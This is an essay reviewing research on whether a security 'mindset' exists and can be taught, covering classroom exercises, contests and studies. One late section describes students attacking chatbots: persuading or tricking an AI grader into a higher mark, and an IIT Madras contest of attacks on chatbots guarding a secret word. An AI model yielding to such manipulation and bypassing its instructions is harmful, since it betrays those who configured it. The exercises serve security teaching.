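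The autumn 2011 course came closest to recording what students noticed unprompted. The University of Washington's *Discussion Boards* included an optional thread called "Security in your everyday life", where students shared photos and anecdotes about security they had come across. But taking part counted towards the participation grade, and exceptional entries could earn extra credit. The thread also couldn't show what students had failed to notice.

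### Stories and card games

In 2010 Kohno replaced the second round of reviews and current-event articles with a science fiction assignment he had developed with Brian David Johnson, a futurist at Intel. They wanted to give students a "predisposition" to think about how people would use a technology, and so a better sense of when it needs security.

Groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology that somebody might want to attack. One suggestion was a glucose monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's blood sugar over the internet. The students had to ask what would happen if everyone used the technology, and what was the worst that could go wrong. With the monitor, the child might want to sneak a cookie, a parent might be controlling, or a software bug might cause a false alarm.

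Each group then outlined a five-part story but didn't have to write it. The parts covered, in order, the characters and the technology, an unexpected effect, its consequences, what it took to fix the problem, and what might follow. Finally, the students wrote two or three pages on what they had learned, including any security issues they hadn't foreseen.

Kohno and Johnson argue that stories can reveal problems that threat modelling misses. For example, someone with a wireless medical implant needs a password that doctors can find in an emergency. If it were tattooed on the patient's body, the patient could never lose it, but the tattoo might remind patients of the concentration camps of the Second World War.

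The evidence that the assignment worked consists of favourable comments from students and the teachers' impressions. Kohno and Johnson suggest that many students thought about the project outside class because it was fun, but they didn't measure this. A teacher trying to build a habit would hope for that result. Some students were surprised that a senior computing course included creative writing, especially as they received the full details after the deadline for dropping the course. The University of Washington lab now uses the assignment only occasionally and gives priority to the security review and an ethics exercise.

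The group also produced a pack of 42 cards for brainstorming about threats. According to Denning, Friedman and Kohno's *The Security Cards* (2013), an information sheet for the pack, the cards are meant to help people explore threats to a particular system and, more broadly, develop a security mindset. The four suits cover the harm an attack could do to people, and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. In one classroom activity from the University of Washington (2013), a teacher describes a system without analysing its security, and groups of three or four students sort each suit by relevance. The cards may well remind students of attackers they would have forgotten, but people who rely on the cards still have to think to use them.

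Control-Alt-Hack, a card game from the same lab, had the more modest aim of entertaining people while giving them some awareness of security. It was not meant to teach anyone how to break into systems. Players take the role of employees at a company of ethical hackers and carry out missions, such as breaking into a power grid at a client's request or turning a robotic vacuum cleaner into a pet toy. Of the 56 missions, 44 deal directly with security.

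Denning, Lerner and colleagues sent about 800 free copies of their game to 150 educators and asked for feedback (*Control-Alt-Hack*, 2013). Only 22 replied, though between them they had used the game with more than 450 students. Fourteen had used it in class. Of these, 11 gave answers that the researchers interpreted as showing greater awareness among students, 10 would use the game again and 13 would recommend it. Two said they would not otherwise have covered the material, and four thought the game had too little educational value.

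The survey's response rate was 15%, so keen teachers are probably overrepresented, and it recorded teachers' impressions of their students rather than what the students did. Two of the researchers part-owned the company that sold the game, although one of the two people who classified the answers had no financial interest in it.

Denning and colleagues also paid 11 people $20 each to play for 40 to 60 minutes and fill in a questionnaire. They found some sign of greater awareness or changed perception in eight of them. Their standard was generous. When asked whether the game had changed their perception of computer security, one of the eight wrote, "No, except that its very complicated." The researchers counted this player as having possibly learned about the creativity of attackers.

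## Whether it is one trait, and whether it can be measured

Schneier and Kohno both write about the security mindset as a single thing that a person has or lacks. Some people in security education see little evidence for one attitude that lets people think like an attacker. They suggest there are several useful attitudes, which go with different roles in developing a system.

Some security roles call for different habits of mind. A tester at a software company succeeds by finding flaws, but a designer who only looked for flaws would never finish a design. An analyst who watches the company's network at night has to stay alert through hundreds of false alarms without getting absorbed in each one. Someone could be very good at one of these jobs and hopeless at another, so a course that produced good testers might do little for designers.

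If the security mindset is a single trait, people who are good at one part of it should tend to be good at the rest. Psychologists use this kind of evidence for general intelligence, since people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles about shapes. Running the same check on the security mindset requires a list of its parts, and researchers' proposed lists differ a good deal.

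### What professionals report

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a brief description of the mindset. From the interviews, they identified three connected parts of the mindset. Monitoring means watching for anything odd that might matter for security. Investigating means checking whether a flaw lies behind an oddity. Evaluating means judging how much the flaw matters in a wider context.

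Abraham Vegh's discovery fits this scheme well. He was monitoring when he spotted an unfamiliar domain in an email from his bank, and investigating when he found that it had no owner and bought it. The student who reviewed the Toyota dealership then evaluated what she had noticed and decided that the dealership could leave its policy alone.

The scheme also clarifies the argument over donotreply.com. Felten thought the companies had noticed the problem but failed at evaluating it, while his commenter suspected they had failed at monitoring.

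Monitoring has to happen without prompting. Investigating takes some initiative too, since nobody told Vegh to spend a few dollars on a domain, but a teacher can set it as an exercise. Evaluating is already a heading in Kohno's security review. When Schneier says that good security professionals can't help noticing how they might shoplift, he is talking mainly about monitoring. A student could therefore get top marks for investigating and evaluating and still lack the habit of monitoring, which is what made the mindset famous.

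Schoenmakers and colleagues report that the three parts develop in different ways. According to *Article Review #1*, a student's coursework summary of the study, participants described learning the mindset through communities and mentors. An inborn inclination may still be what draws people to such communities, and people are unreliable judges of where their abilities came from.

The participants mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. Schoenmakers and colleagues note that earlier writing on the mindset had not mentioned these drawbacks. Monitoring seems the most likely cause, since an engineer can stop investigating after work but may not be able to stop noticing possible problems. If the interviewees are right about these harms, a course that fulfilled Kohno's promise about product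 advertisements could leave some students worse off.

### What 21 interviews can't show

Everyone in the study claimed to have the mindset, so there was no comparison group. If someone interviewed 21 proofreaders, they would probably say that they watch for anything odd on the page, look into it, and decide whether it is worth raising with the author. Nurses and tax inspectors might say much the same. The three parts may well describe how security professionals think without distinguishing them from other careful people.

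For the same reason, the interviews can't show that the mindset is rare. The researchers went looking for people who had it, so the number they found, 21, doesn't show how common it is.

The participants also knew roughly what the researchers meant by a security mindset before agreeing that they had one, so some of their answers may echo the description. The study relied on self-reports, and people who think of themselves as vigilant remember the flaws they spotted but usually never hear about the ones they missed.

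An earlier study did have a comparison group, though it measured suspicion instead of the security mindset. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, a paper on choosing recruits for military cyber roles, summarises the study. It found that cybersecurity personnel were more suspicious than other military personnel, and that those who had served longer in cybersecurity roles were even more suspicious.

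This pattern would appear if the work made people suspicious, but also if nobody changed and the more trusting people left earlier. The first explanation would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach the mindset, but researchers would have to follow the same people for years to tell the two apart. Suspicion is also a poor proxy for the ability to notice flaws, since someone can distrust all their colleagues and still fail to notice an unlocked door.

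### What an attacker needs

Hamman and Hopkinson based their definition of adversarial thinking on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence. Sternberg divides the intellect into analytical, creative and practical parts, and holds that a person can be strong in one and weak in another. Hamman and Hopkinson match these parts to the technological capability, unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning of skilled hackers. Under their definition, thinking adversarially means taking on all three, as an actor takes on a character.

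Their best example is an intruder whom Clifford Stoll described in 1988. The intruder had the technological capability, since he knew the Unix operating system about as well as a professional administrator. The popular text editor Gnu-Emacs had a mail feature that moved files into other users' directories. He realised that he could also use it to move a file into the system's own directory, and that the right file would give him control of the whole machine. This took an unconventional perspective, because nobody had a legitimate reason to send mail there and the developers had probably never considered it. He then reasoned strategically, installing back doors so that he could return after the owners patched the system and altering the logs to hide his visits.

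The trick with the mail feature closely resembles Schneier's thought about the ants. In both cases the sender can choose any destination, but the designers had imagined only sensible ones.

Hamman and Hopkinson think universities already teach technological capability well, though they believe students need some innate technical ability. They are also optimistic that strategic reasoning can be taught. They quote Colin Camerer, who studies how people behave in strategic games, comparing it to windsurfing or skiing, which are unnatural but teachable. Their own experiment with game theory lessons also suggested this.

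"Embracing the Kobayashi Maru" predicts that the unconventional perspective will be hard to teach because most technically minded people are "left-brained" and prefer rules to unusual ideas. This argument is weak, since the popular division of people into left-brained and right-brained has little support in neuroscience. The paper's better point is that nobody yet knew whether exercises such as the pi exam, on which students were told to cheat, develop students' ability or merely reveal it. Perhaps the students in that class could all have cheated just as well on the first day of term.

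The three components are also less well established than they look. Hamman and Hopkinson favour Sternberg's theory for its simplicity and explanatory power, and illustrate it with famous hackers, but they don't test a group of hackers to see whether the three abilities vary separately. If they had used a different theory of intelligence, they might have ended up with two components or five.

Hamman and Hopkinson list abilities, while the list Schoenmakers and colleagues drew from interviews describes what people do with them, so nothing in Hamman and Hopkinson's definition quite corresponds to monitoring. The unconventional perspective comes closest. For example, students learn that routers split packets too large for the next link. An attacker realises that he can split packets himself, in peculiar ways, and perhaps crash a computer or slip past a firewall. But a student could easily have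 that idea for the first time when answering an exam question, and someone could have all three abilities without using them until asked.

Technical knowledge looks the most teachable of these parts, followed by evaluating, which depends heavily on knowing what things are worth and how often attacks happen. Strategic reasoning also looks promising. Investigating is harder to place because it requires both techniques that a teacher can drill and a curiosity that may be harder to teach. Monitoring and the unconventional perspective, the parts closest to what Schneier had in mind, are the doubtful cases, although neither paper shows that teaching them fails.

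### Whether the parts go together

A small study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives some idea of how the parts combine in individual students. In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) gave 15 computer science students an hour each to work on a text adventure game while thinking aloud. When a player paused the game, it produced a passcode that recorded the player's progress. The students had to improve this system and were told in the instructions that players would try to cheat.

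Only two of the students had taken a cryptography course. One of them encrypted the passcode with AES, a strong modern cipher and a much better choice than the simple letter-shifting that three others used. But neither of the two added any other kind of defence, such as checking that a player had the items needed to reach a level, while nine of the other 13 students did. Jensen and colleagues suspect that knowing cryptography narrowed the pair's thinking. Two students are too few to settle that, but they are an example of technical capability without much breadth of imagination.

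Other results from the study seem to favour a single trait. Students who described the task as a matter of security tended to recognise more threats and to make more design decisions aimed at stopping them. Jensen and colleagues take this as a sign that the facets of a security mindset are related.

Several abilities could also look like one because some students understand that they are supposed to look for attacks and others don't. A student who misses the point of an assignment will do badly on every part of it, so scores on the different parts will rise and fall together even if each requires a separate ability. Despite the warning about cheats, nine of the 15 didn't describe the task as being about security, and two of those nine never considered any threat. One of the two was confident that "there are no crazy people" who would start a million games.

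### Breaking and building

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that finding flaws and avoiding them take the same mindset. LessWrong's wiki entry *Security Mindset*, which he last edited in 2022, draws this distinction from Yudkowsky's dialogues. A designer who is good at spotting flaws could go on finding and patching them forever. To build something secure, the designer needs an argument that it is secure. That argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and should establish a guarantee worth having.

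The number of assumptions a design relies on affects how likely it is to be safe. Suppose a design is safe only if ten independent assumptions all hold, and each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the designer changes the design so that it needs only three of them, the chance rises to about 86%. If those three are each 99% likely, it is about 97%.

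If a system's security depends on ten assumptions, an attacker needs only one of them to be false. Finding the false assumption is a different task from redesigning the system so that seven of the ten no longer matter. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral takes the second approach when she replaces a hidden password file with hashes.

But the two tasks must overlap, because a designer can hardly know whether an assumption is 95% or 99% certain without imagining ways it could fail, as attackers do. Schneier presumably had this in mind when he asked what someone proposing a new security design had broken.

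Demski offers no data, but three contests from 2015 and 2016, described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), tested both skills in the same people. Most contestants had just completed a series of online security courses, and they had been programming for more than nine years on average.

Teams first spent about two weeks building a program to a specification. In one contest, they wrote software for a cash machine and a bank that had to communicate safely while an attacker intercepted their messages. Teams then had another two weeks to break each other's programs, with access to the source code. Finally, the builders could fix what the breakers had found.

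To show that a program was insecure, a breaking team had to submit a test case demonstrating the fault, which software checked automatically. An ordinary bug was worth 25 points and a security exploit 100. If four teams found the same exploit, they got 25 points each, so teams had an incentive to look for flaws that others would miss.

Of the 141 breaking teams, 115 had also produced a working program in the building phase. These teams found significantly more security bugs than the other 26. Larger teams also found more. About a quarter of the teams used advanced methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, but this gave them no significant advantage.

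Perhaps building a system teaches people how similar systems fail. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), an earlier paper on the first two contests, describes this idea as intuitive. But it also reports that of the 108 breaking teams, 93 had built a qualifying program, 12 had tried and failed, and only three had made no attempt. The comparison was therefore mostly between teams that could get a program working and teams that couldn't, and better programmers may simply be better at both building and breaking.

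The contests therefore provide very little evidence about people who break systems and never build any. A better experiment would randomly assign half the teams to build a program before attacking similar ones, while the other half spent the same two weeks on something else.

On the building side, the choice of programming language mattered. After allowing for other factors, the odds that breakers would find a security flaw were about 11 times as high for programs in C or C++ as for those in statically typed languages such as Java. Breakers found flaws in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++. These languages let a programmer misuse the computer's memory in ways that safer languages forbid. A team that picked Java therefore ruled out a whole class of flaws without having to think of any of them, which is the kind of move Demski recommends.

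Programming language can't explain all the flaws, though. All seven C and C++ programs in the cash machine contest had security flaws, and none was the kind of crash that memory mistakes cause. Building securely also seems to depend a good deal on knowing which existing code to use. Parker and colleagues found that successful builders typically relied on existing cryptographic libraries, whereas unsuccessful ones often left cryptography out or got it wrong.

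In the fixing phase, builders had a list of faults in their programs, with a test case for each, and could win back points when one fix dealt with several reports. Yet many teams fixed nothing, and the fixes covered only about a quarter of the valid reports in the first contest and under half in the other two. Parker and colleagues suspected that teams far from the lead saw no point in fixing faults, and that online students had already done enough to pass. They changed the prizes in the third contest, but this didn't seem to help.

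Something similar happened in the Wisconsin study. The game let players restore their health by typing a number, and it accepted any number, however large. Seven students exploited this while trying out the game. According to Jensen and colleagues' lists of participants, only three of the seven went on to cap health at the maximum. Three other students added the cap without having carried out the attack. The students had only an hour, and some of the other four may have meant to fix the flaw later, but it was about the easiest one in the game to fix.

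Skill at breaking systems and skill at building secure ones are related, at least among people who attempt both, but being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. An employer who wants secure designs should be wary of hiring on hacking contest results alone, and a teacher with the same goal should set some building exercises.

### Tests of knowledge and aptitude

Researchers have several ways to measure what people know about security. One is a concept inventory, a standard test of whether students understand the central ideas of a subject, whose wrong answers are usually based on common misunderstandings. Jensen and colleagues note that cybersecurity now has such inventories, as well as a measure of how confident students feel about secure programming. They complain that most research on security education relies on counting students' mistakes or testing their recall of simple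 facts before and after a lesson.

A good concept inventory can show, for instance, whether a class understands that encrypting a message doesn't prove who sent it. But like other exams, it measures how students answer when asked, so it can't show whether a student would have wondered on their own who sent the message.

Aptitude tests aim to predict how well people will do a job. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes a study that compared 12 measures of ability, personality and motivation with supervisors' ratings of 139 people in various cybersecurity jobs. Five of the measures had a significant correlation with the ratings:

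| Measure | Correlation with supervisors' ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Learning orientation | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 |
| Problem-solving ability | 0.29 |
| Error detection ability | 0.23 |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 |

These correlations are modest. Even learning orientation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in ratings (0.32 squared). With 12 measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 0.6 significant results on average, so it is unlikely that all five are due to chance. Emotional stability is the least certain, since its correlation is close to the roughly 0.17 needed for significance with 139 people.

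Technical knowledge had no significant relationship with the ratings, but this may be because everyone in the sample had enough of it. All 139 people already worked in cybersecurity, and their employers had presumably turned away applicants who knew too little. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score most, because all of them are tall. The result therefore gives little support to Schneier's view that domain expertise is the easy part.

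Error detection sounds closest to the security mindset. Its correlation of 0.23 explains about 5% of the variation, and because the sample was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.38. People taking an error detection test also normally know that there are errors to find.

Supervisors' ratings are a doubtful measure of the security mindset. A supervisor sees the flaws that an employee reports but has no list of the ones the employee missed. An employee who keeps finding flaws in the supervisor's plans may also get an unfairly low rating. Schoenmakers and colleagues heard about tension at work, which suggests that this happens.

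### Why unprompted noticing is hard to test

The natural way to test whether someone notices security flaws unprompted is to hide one in a task that seems to be about something else. For example, a tester might ask a candidate to improve the layout of a web page that reveals other customers' addresses. The tester doesn't mention security and sees whether the candidate brings up the addresses.

Someone who reports a problem on every page would pass this test, so the tester also needs pages without flaws, which are easy to include. A harder problem is that the test works properly only once, because a candidate who finds one planted flaw, or hears about it afterwards, will start looking for others.

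Testing a person on a single planted flaw reveals very little about them. If the average correlation between spotting one flaw and spotting another is *r*, a standard formula predicts that the total score on *k* flaws will have a correlation of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with the score on a second, similar set. Suppose *r* is 0.2, a plausible figure for individual test questions. For ten flaws, the predicted correlation is about 0.71, which is good enough for most research. For one flaw it is 0.2, and choosing between two candidates on that basis would be little better than choosing at random.

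An exam can include ten questions, but hiding ten flaws in one afternoon's work would soon stop testing whether people notice flaws unprompted. A company could avoid this problem with its own staff by spreading the flaws over a year of ordinary work, provided nobody talked about them, but it couldn't do that with job applicants. Researchers who only need to compare groups can plant one flaw per person and recruit many people.

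## What students can do when told to think like attackers

A teacher can test prompted performance just by telling students to look for a weakness and seeing what they find. The results bear directly on the harshest claim about the mindset, Coral's view that "happy innocents" can't find a system's flaws even when asked to. If many people are like that, many students in an ordinary class should fail.

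### The exam that students had to cheat in

Conti and Caroland (2011), in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, describe in more detail the pi exam that Schneier later publicised. The title refers to a *Star Trek* training exercise that Captain Kirk won by reprogramming it. The 20 students were taking the first run of a government course on cyber warfare. They protested loudly until the teachers explained that they were supposed to cheat. They could work together, and the best cheat would win a prize.

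The teachers caught nobody. Several students hid a slip of paper under the keyboard. The runner-up remade his desk nameplate with the digits in fine print on the side facing him. The winner made a false cover for a course textbook, replaced some of the text with digits in the same font, size and colour, and stuck it on with hairspray.

In the discussion afterwards, one student pointed out that the teachers often handed out spare paper from the printer tray. He would have put answer sheets in the tray and then asked for some paper, so that a teacher would hand him the answers. He had presumably watched the teachers do this many times, but as far as anyone knows, he saw it as a weakness only once he had a reason to cheat.

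The exam was easy to cheat on. Students had computers in front of them, didn't have to clear their desks and wrote on their own paper, and Conti and Caroland admit that they "didn't try all that hard" to catch anyone. The blog post *exam security* (Offsetting Behaviour, 2012) notes that ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the tricks, such as varying the colour of exam booklets from year to year and having invigilators approach students from behind.

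Conti and Caroland considered a version in which students would have to cheat without being told to. They decided this would put students in an unfair ethical dilemma and expected most or all of them to fail rather than cheat. It would also have been a poor test of whether students notice gaps unprompted, because an honest student who spotted a gap and left it alone would hand in the same blank page as one who never saw it.

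### Breaking rules and exploiting them

The University of Birmingham later ran its own version of the exam. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (Bowden, Chothia and colleagues, 2024) reports that 86 third-year students on an advanced security module had to write the first 60 digits of pi, for 2% of their module mark. They received the question, the location and a page of rules two weeks beforehand. The teachers promised to enforce the rules to the letter and said there were no others. Breaking them could cost a student the 2%, but the university would not treat it as misconduct.

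Conti and Caroland encouraged students to break the rules, while Bowden and colleagues wanted students to find ways around them. Schneier (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The Big Idea*, where he defines a hack as something that a system permits but its designers did not anticipate or want. His main example is a tax loophole. Someone who uses one follows the tax code but pays less than its authors intended, whereas someone who hides income breaks the law.

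The Birmingham teachers deliberately left gaps in their rules. Students had to stay in their seats "once seated", so anyone who never sat down could walk around the room. The rules banned laptops, tablets, smartphones, smart watches, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. They didn't ban walkie-talkies, which use neither Wi-Fi nor Bluetooth, and one student brought in a server. Students couldn't bring anything written or printed, so one student baked a pie and encoded the digits in the shapes on its crust.

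Another student printed a false back for an ID card, with the digits of pi in place of the usual numbers. This broke the rule against printed material and worked only because the student concealed it well enough that no invigilator spotted it. The student with the pie instead had to read the rule closely and see the difference between what it forbade and what it was meant to prevent.

Of the 64 students who described their final method, 48 (75%) used a loophole, eight broke the rules and 16 relied on other students. Some answers fell into more than one category. Seven of the 16 planned as a team, and one group flew a drone past the window with the digits on a poster. The other nine copied from students who had succeeded. Four students memorised digits, which was allowed but was not the purpose of the exercise.

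The teachers had planted gaps and told students to look for them, so finding one was a bit like solving a puzzle with a known answer. But students also found gaps that nobody had planned, even though the teachers were security specialists and the rules filled only a single page. Under the original rules, a student could have passed by writing the words "the first 60 digits of pi", and the teachers had to ban this after somebody suggested it. Encoding the digits, as with the pie, became the most popular method, used by 24 of the 64, though the teachers hadn't thought of it as an obvious solution.

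### A test that everyone passes

All 86 students passed the Birmingham exam, but it was lenient. The teachers had warned that anyone seen breaking the rules would have to leave and would fail, but the invigilators just told offenders to stop or put the item away, and let them try something else. Some of the students who copied had arrived with no plan, so a student could pass without having any idea how to beat the rules.

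A test that everyone passes can't rank people, so it can't predict who will be good at a security job or who notices flaws unprompted. Both sets of teachers awarded prizes for the best methods, but a prize for imagination depends on the judges' taste. The pass rate is still useful evidence that the tested ability is common among these students, though it doesn't show how many of them are exceptionally good at it.

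Kaminsky's complaint that nobody had measured learning applies to both exams. Conti and Caroland say that cheating exercises stay with students for a long time and teach them to evaluate a system, but they report no follow-up. Bowden and colleagues take the popularity of loopholes as a sign that their exam taught its lesson well. However, their students were already halfway through a module about exploiting systems, and there is no record of how they would have done on its first day. The teachers say they would like to measure the academic benefits more precisely in future.

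The students in both exams were also taking security courses, so they were more likely than most people to enjoy this kind of task. A fairer test of Coral's claim would use students who hadn't chosen security.

### What beginners noticed

Young and Krishnamurthi studied such a group at Brown University in autumn 2020. Their students were taking an accelerated introductory computing course, which began with 122 people and ended with 114. Most were in their first year and had little or no security education.

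Most of the programming assignments came with something to read or watch about computing and society, and a question to answer in no more than three paragraphs. Young and Krishnamurthi analysed seven of these questions that called for adversarial thinking. They used the term broadly, to include taking the viewpoint of people the designers had overlooked as well as an attacker's. Students got very little teaching on the subject. They had one class discussion, which wasn't specifically about adversarial thinking, and typically about 50 words of feedback on each answer.

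The researchers sampled every fifth individual answer and every third group answer, and checked each for four things:

- **Experimenting:** trying something out and reflecting on the result, beyond what the assignment required.
- **Implementation:** speculating about how the software works inside.
- **Understanding:** considering other people's goals or experiences, questioning the assumptions behind the software, or identifying unintended uses.
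- **Reference:** mentioning material from earlier assignments.

The two coders agreed on 97% of their decisions, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.93 is excellent, but it is partly due to the broad code for understanding. An answer could receive that code in any of several ways, because the coders couldn't agree reliably when they tried to score each way separately. An answer with this code therefore didn't necessarily describe an attack.

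| Assignment | Answers sampled | Experimenting | Implementation | Understanding | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trick a plagiarism detector | 25 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Explain how pooling opinions can go wrong | 25 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Explore how websites handle names | 25 | 11 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Find similar YouTube searches with different results | 24 | 11 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Show how a familiar system imposes its designers' view of the world | 20 | 0 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
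| Find ways to abuse the class discussion forum | 24 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Name human qualities that user profiles could mishandle | 20 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 |

The forum assignment is the closest to a security question. It asked students to identify "non-obvious or hidden" ways to abuse the class's discussion software, and told them that plausible speculation was enough. Of the 24 sampled answers, 23 were coded as showing understanding, which in this assignment mainly meant finding an unintended use. One student noticed that staff had a yellow star next to their names, so anyone could add a star emoji to the end of their surname and fool people who weren't looking closely. Another pointed out that the forum seemed to be designed as if only students would abuse it.

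These answers required no technical knowledge, and none of the 24 speculated about how the forum's software worked. Young and Krishnamurthi found that students mostly discussed social problems and made few technical observations. Even so, the students could find plausible failures in systems far more complicated than anything they could build.

So Coral's happy innocents seem to be uncommon, at least at Brown, although the sample was only 24 students and the true share who would fail the forum assignment could be as high as a fifth. In the Wisconsin study, two of the 15 students never considered any threat. Some people do fail when asked, but they were a minority in both groups.

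The students did better than psychology might have led one to expect. People often struggle to see a new use for a familiar object, which psychologists call functional fixedness. In a classic problem, people have to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks, and many don't think to empty the box and use it as a shelf. Young and Krishnamurthi suggest that their students did better because they started with a whole system and imagined a different outcome, while someone with the candle has a goal and needs an unusual way to reach it. But the pi exams resemble the candle problem, and students did well on those too. It may have helped that they were free to use anything in the room, whereas nothing in the candle problem suggests that the box is more than packaging.

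### What they didn't do unasked

By contrast, none of the 20 sampled groups earned the code for experimenting on the assignment about designers' assumptions, which asked them to show how a popular site or app forced them to "live in someone else's imagination". Young and Krishnamurthi thought the assignment lent itself to experiments, because a group could have opened an account as an imaginary user and explored the system from that person's point of view, but the question didn't ask for this.

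The other assignments fit the same pattern. Three of them, on plagiarism, names and YouTube, told students to try something out or explore a system. In those, 35 of 74 answers earned the code for experimenting, although merely following the instructions didn't count. In the remaining four assignments, only eight of 89 did. Part of the gap has other explanations. The forum assignment said that students didn't have to test their claims, and forbade them to try anything on a friend without permission. Experiments also take time, and the students had a program to write. Still, students seem to have explored mainly when the assignment prompted them to.

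This shows that even willing students tend to do only what a question requires. That would matter in security work, where the first oddity is often only a clue, as it was for Abraham Vegh. It doesn't show how well students notice flaws unprompted, because every question pointed them towards some problem with technology, and people can notice a flaw without running an experiment.

Students also rarely mentioned earlier assignments, doing so in only six of 113 sampled answers from the second week onwards. Young and Krishnamurthi see this as a possible lack of transfer, but they think the count may be too low, because students had to keep their answers short and could have used an earlier idea without saying so. Some may have done this. In the first week, students used odd characters to trick the plagiarism detector, and a week later, many more of them tried odd characters when they explored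 how websites handle names. The researchers don't claim that the first assignment caused the increase, since the reading, class discussion or feedback could also explain it.

Young and Krishnamurthi are cautious about their results. Brown is a highly competitive private university, and they acknowledge that students with less preparation in computing might have done worse. The two coders were the course's professor and the teaching assistant in charge of the readings, so they may have judged the answers too generously. High agreement between them doesn't rule this out, because both could have had the same bias. The pandemic may also have affected the answers, since many students were taking one course instead of the usual four and had more time for it.

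The quality of the answers dropped in the last assignment, and students complained at the end of the course that the work had become repetitive. This raises a doubt about Kohno's approach, which relies on repetition to turn a routine into a habit. Tiredness at the end of a difficult term may also explain the drop, and students who write security reviews may find the work less repetitive because they can choose a new subject each time.

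### Attacking an AI grader

Some teachers now use an AI system as the target. Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, built a chatbot and instructed it not to give anyone an A. Her students have to persuade or trick it into giving them a better mark, and the mark they end up with is their real mark for the assignment. The exercise, Hack Your Grade, was on an OpenAI training site by August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). *Issue 1* (OpenAI, 2026), a newsletter for teachers, presented it in June 2026 as a way to teach adversarial thinking.

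In an interview with OpenAI, Bent says that some students relied on persistence and persuasion, while others used technical tricks. The Birmingham students could read all the rules in advance, but the Duke students had to work out how the chatbot behaved by testing it and revising their approach, which is closer to what an attacker faces with a real AI system. The Duke exercise also gives students who would otherwise stop at their first idea a reason to continue, because they can see from their mark how far they still have to go.

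Bent reports that students enjoyed the exercise and said it helped them think like a hacker. But she doesn't say how many got an A, or how they would have done at the start of the course. OpenAI also has an interest in promoting the exercise, since the chatbot runs on one of its models.

A harder task can separate students who would all pass an easy one. *The Command Paradox* describes a November 2025 contest at IIT Madras, an Indian university, in which 785 students wrote short attacks on chatbots guarding a secret word. Only 3.3% of the attempts worked, but the best attack beat 61% of the defences. The contest was still an imperfect measure of talent, because students who shared an attack with classmates did better on average than those who wrote their own.

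### An ability without a habit

These results are good evidence against the view that only a few people can think like an attacker. The students were mostly young people at good universities who had chosen to study computing, so the general population might do worse. But the beginners at Brown had hardly any security training, and nearly all of those sampled did what the forum question asked. Someone who still believes the ability is rare would have to say the tasks were too easy. That is a reasonable reply if they mean what Coral calls deep security, because none of these teachers asked students to design something that would withstand attack.

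These results don't test the claim that few people have the habit, because students who are told to cheat know that there is a weakness worth finding and that nobody will mind if they use it. Young and Krishnamurthi recognise this limit in their own study. They ultimately want to know whether a former student designing a face recognition system would foresee the possible harms and speak up about them, but they accept that their study can't easily answer this.

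Suppose that 95% of engineers would find a particular flaw if asked to look for it, but only 5% would notice it unasked. Exercises like these would measure only the first number, but the second would matter a great deal at work. If ten such engineers worked on the system and nobody raised the subject, the chance that at least one would notice the flaw would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming that they notice things independently. If a manager asked just one of them to look for it, the chance that the engineer would find it would be 95%.

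If the real numbers are anything like this, a company could make up for much of the missing habit by asking its engineers at every design meeting to look for flaws. But somebody still has to decide what to ask about. The company might always ask about a payment system before launching it, but not think to ask about the return address on its automatic emails.

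## What teaching adds: studies that test before and after

The students who beat the pi exams took the test only once, so their success doesn't show how much teaching helped them. Some teachers of adversarial thinking have tested a class before and after a lesson, but good comparisons with an untaught group are much harder to find.

### Two hours of game theory

In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Afterwards the students were better at anticipating other people's strategic choices. The improvement was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, but a significant gain can still be small.

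Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, draws on the same article. One of its games is the traveling hacker's dilemma, in which Veryl and Ruth Ann lose identical code-cracking devices in their airport luggage. The claims agent knows that the device cost between $100 and $500, and asks each of them to write down its value separately. If they write the same figure, both receive it. If not, the agent treats the lower figure as the true value and pays $50 more than that to the person who wrote it and $50 less to the other.

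If Veryl expects Ruth Ann to write $500, he should write $499 and collect $549. But she may expect that and write $498, in which case he should write $497. If both keep reasoning this way, they end up writing $100, the only pair of answers where neither could gain by changing theirs alone. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* reports that real players never choose $100 in experiments, and that they take home more money because of it. Most people stop at the obvious answer or one step below it, and hardly anyone goes further than three steps. The textbook therefore suggests writing $498 or $497.

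Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. The skill is to guess how far ahead an opponent will think, then think one step further. Hamman believes defenders especially need the practice, because attackers naturally think about the defender, while defenders think about what they are protecting and so make predictable choices.

### What the test rewards

Hamman also developed the lessons into a module for other teachers. In *Adversarial Thinking*, Katz describes teaching the module at Georgia Southern University in spring 2019 and the exercise his students did before and after it.

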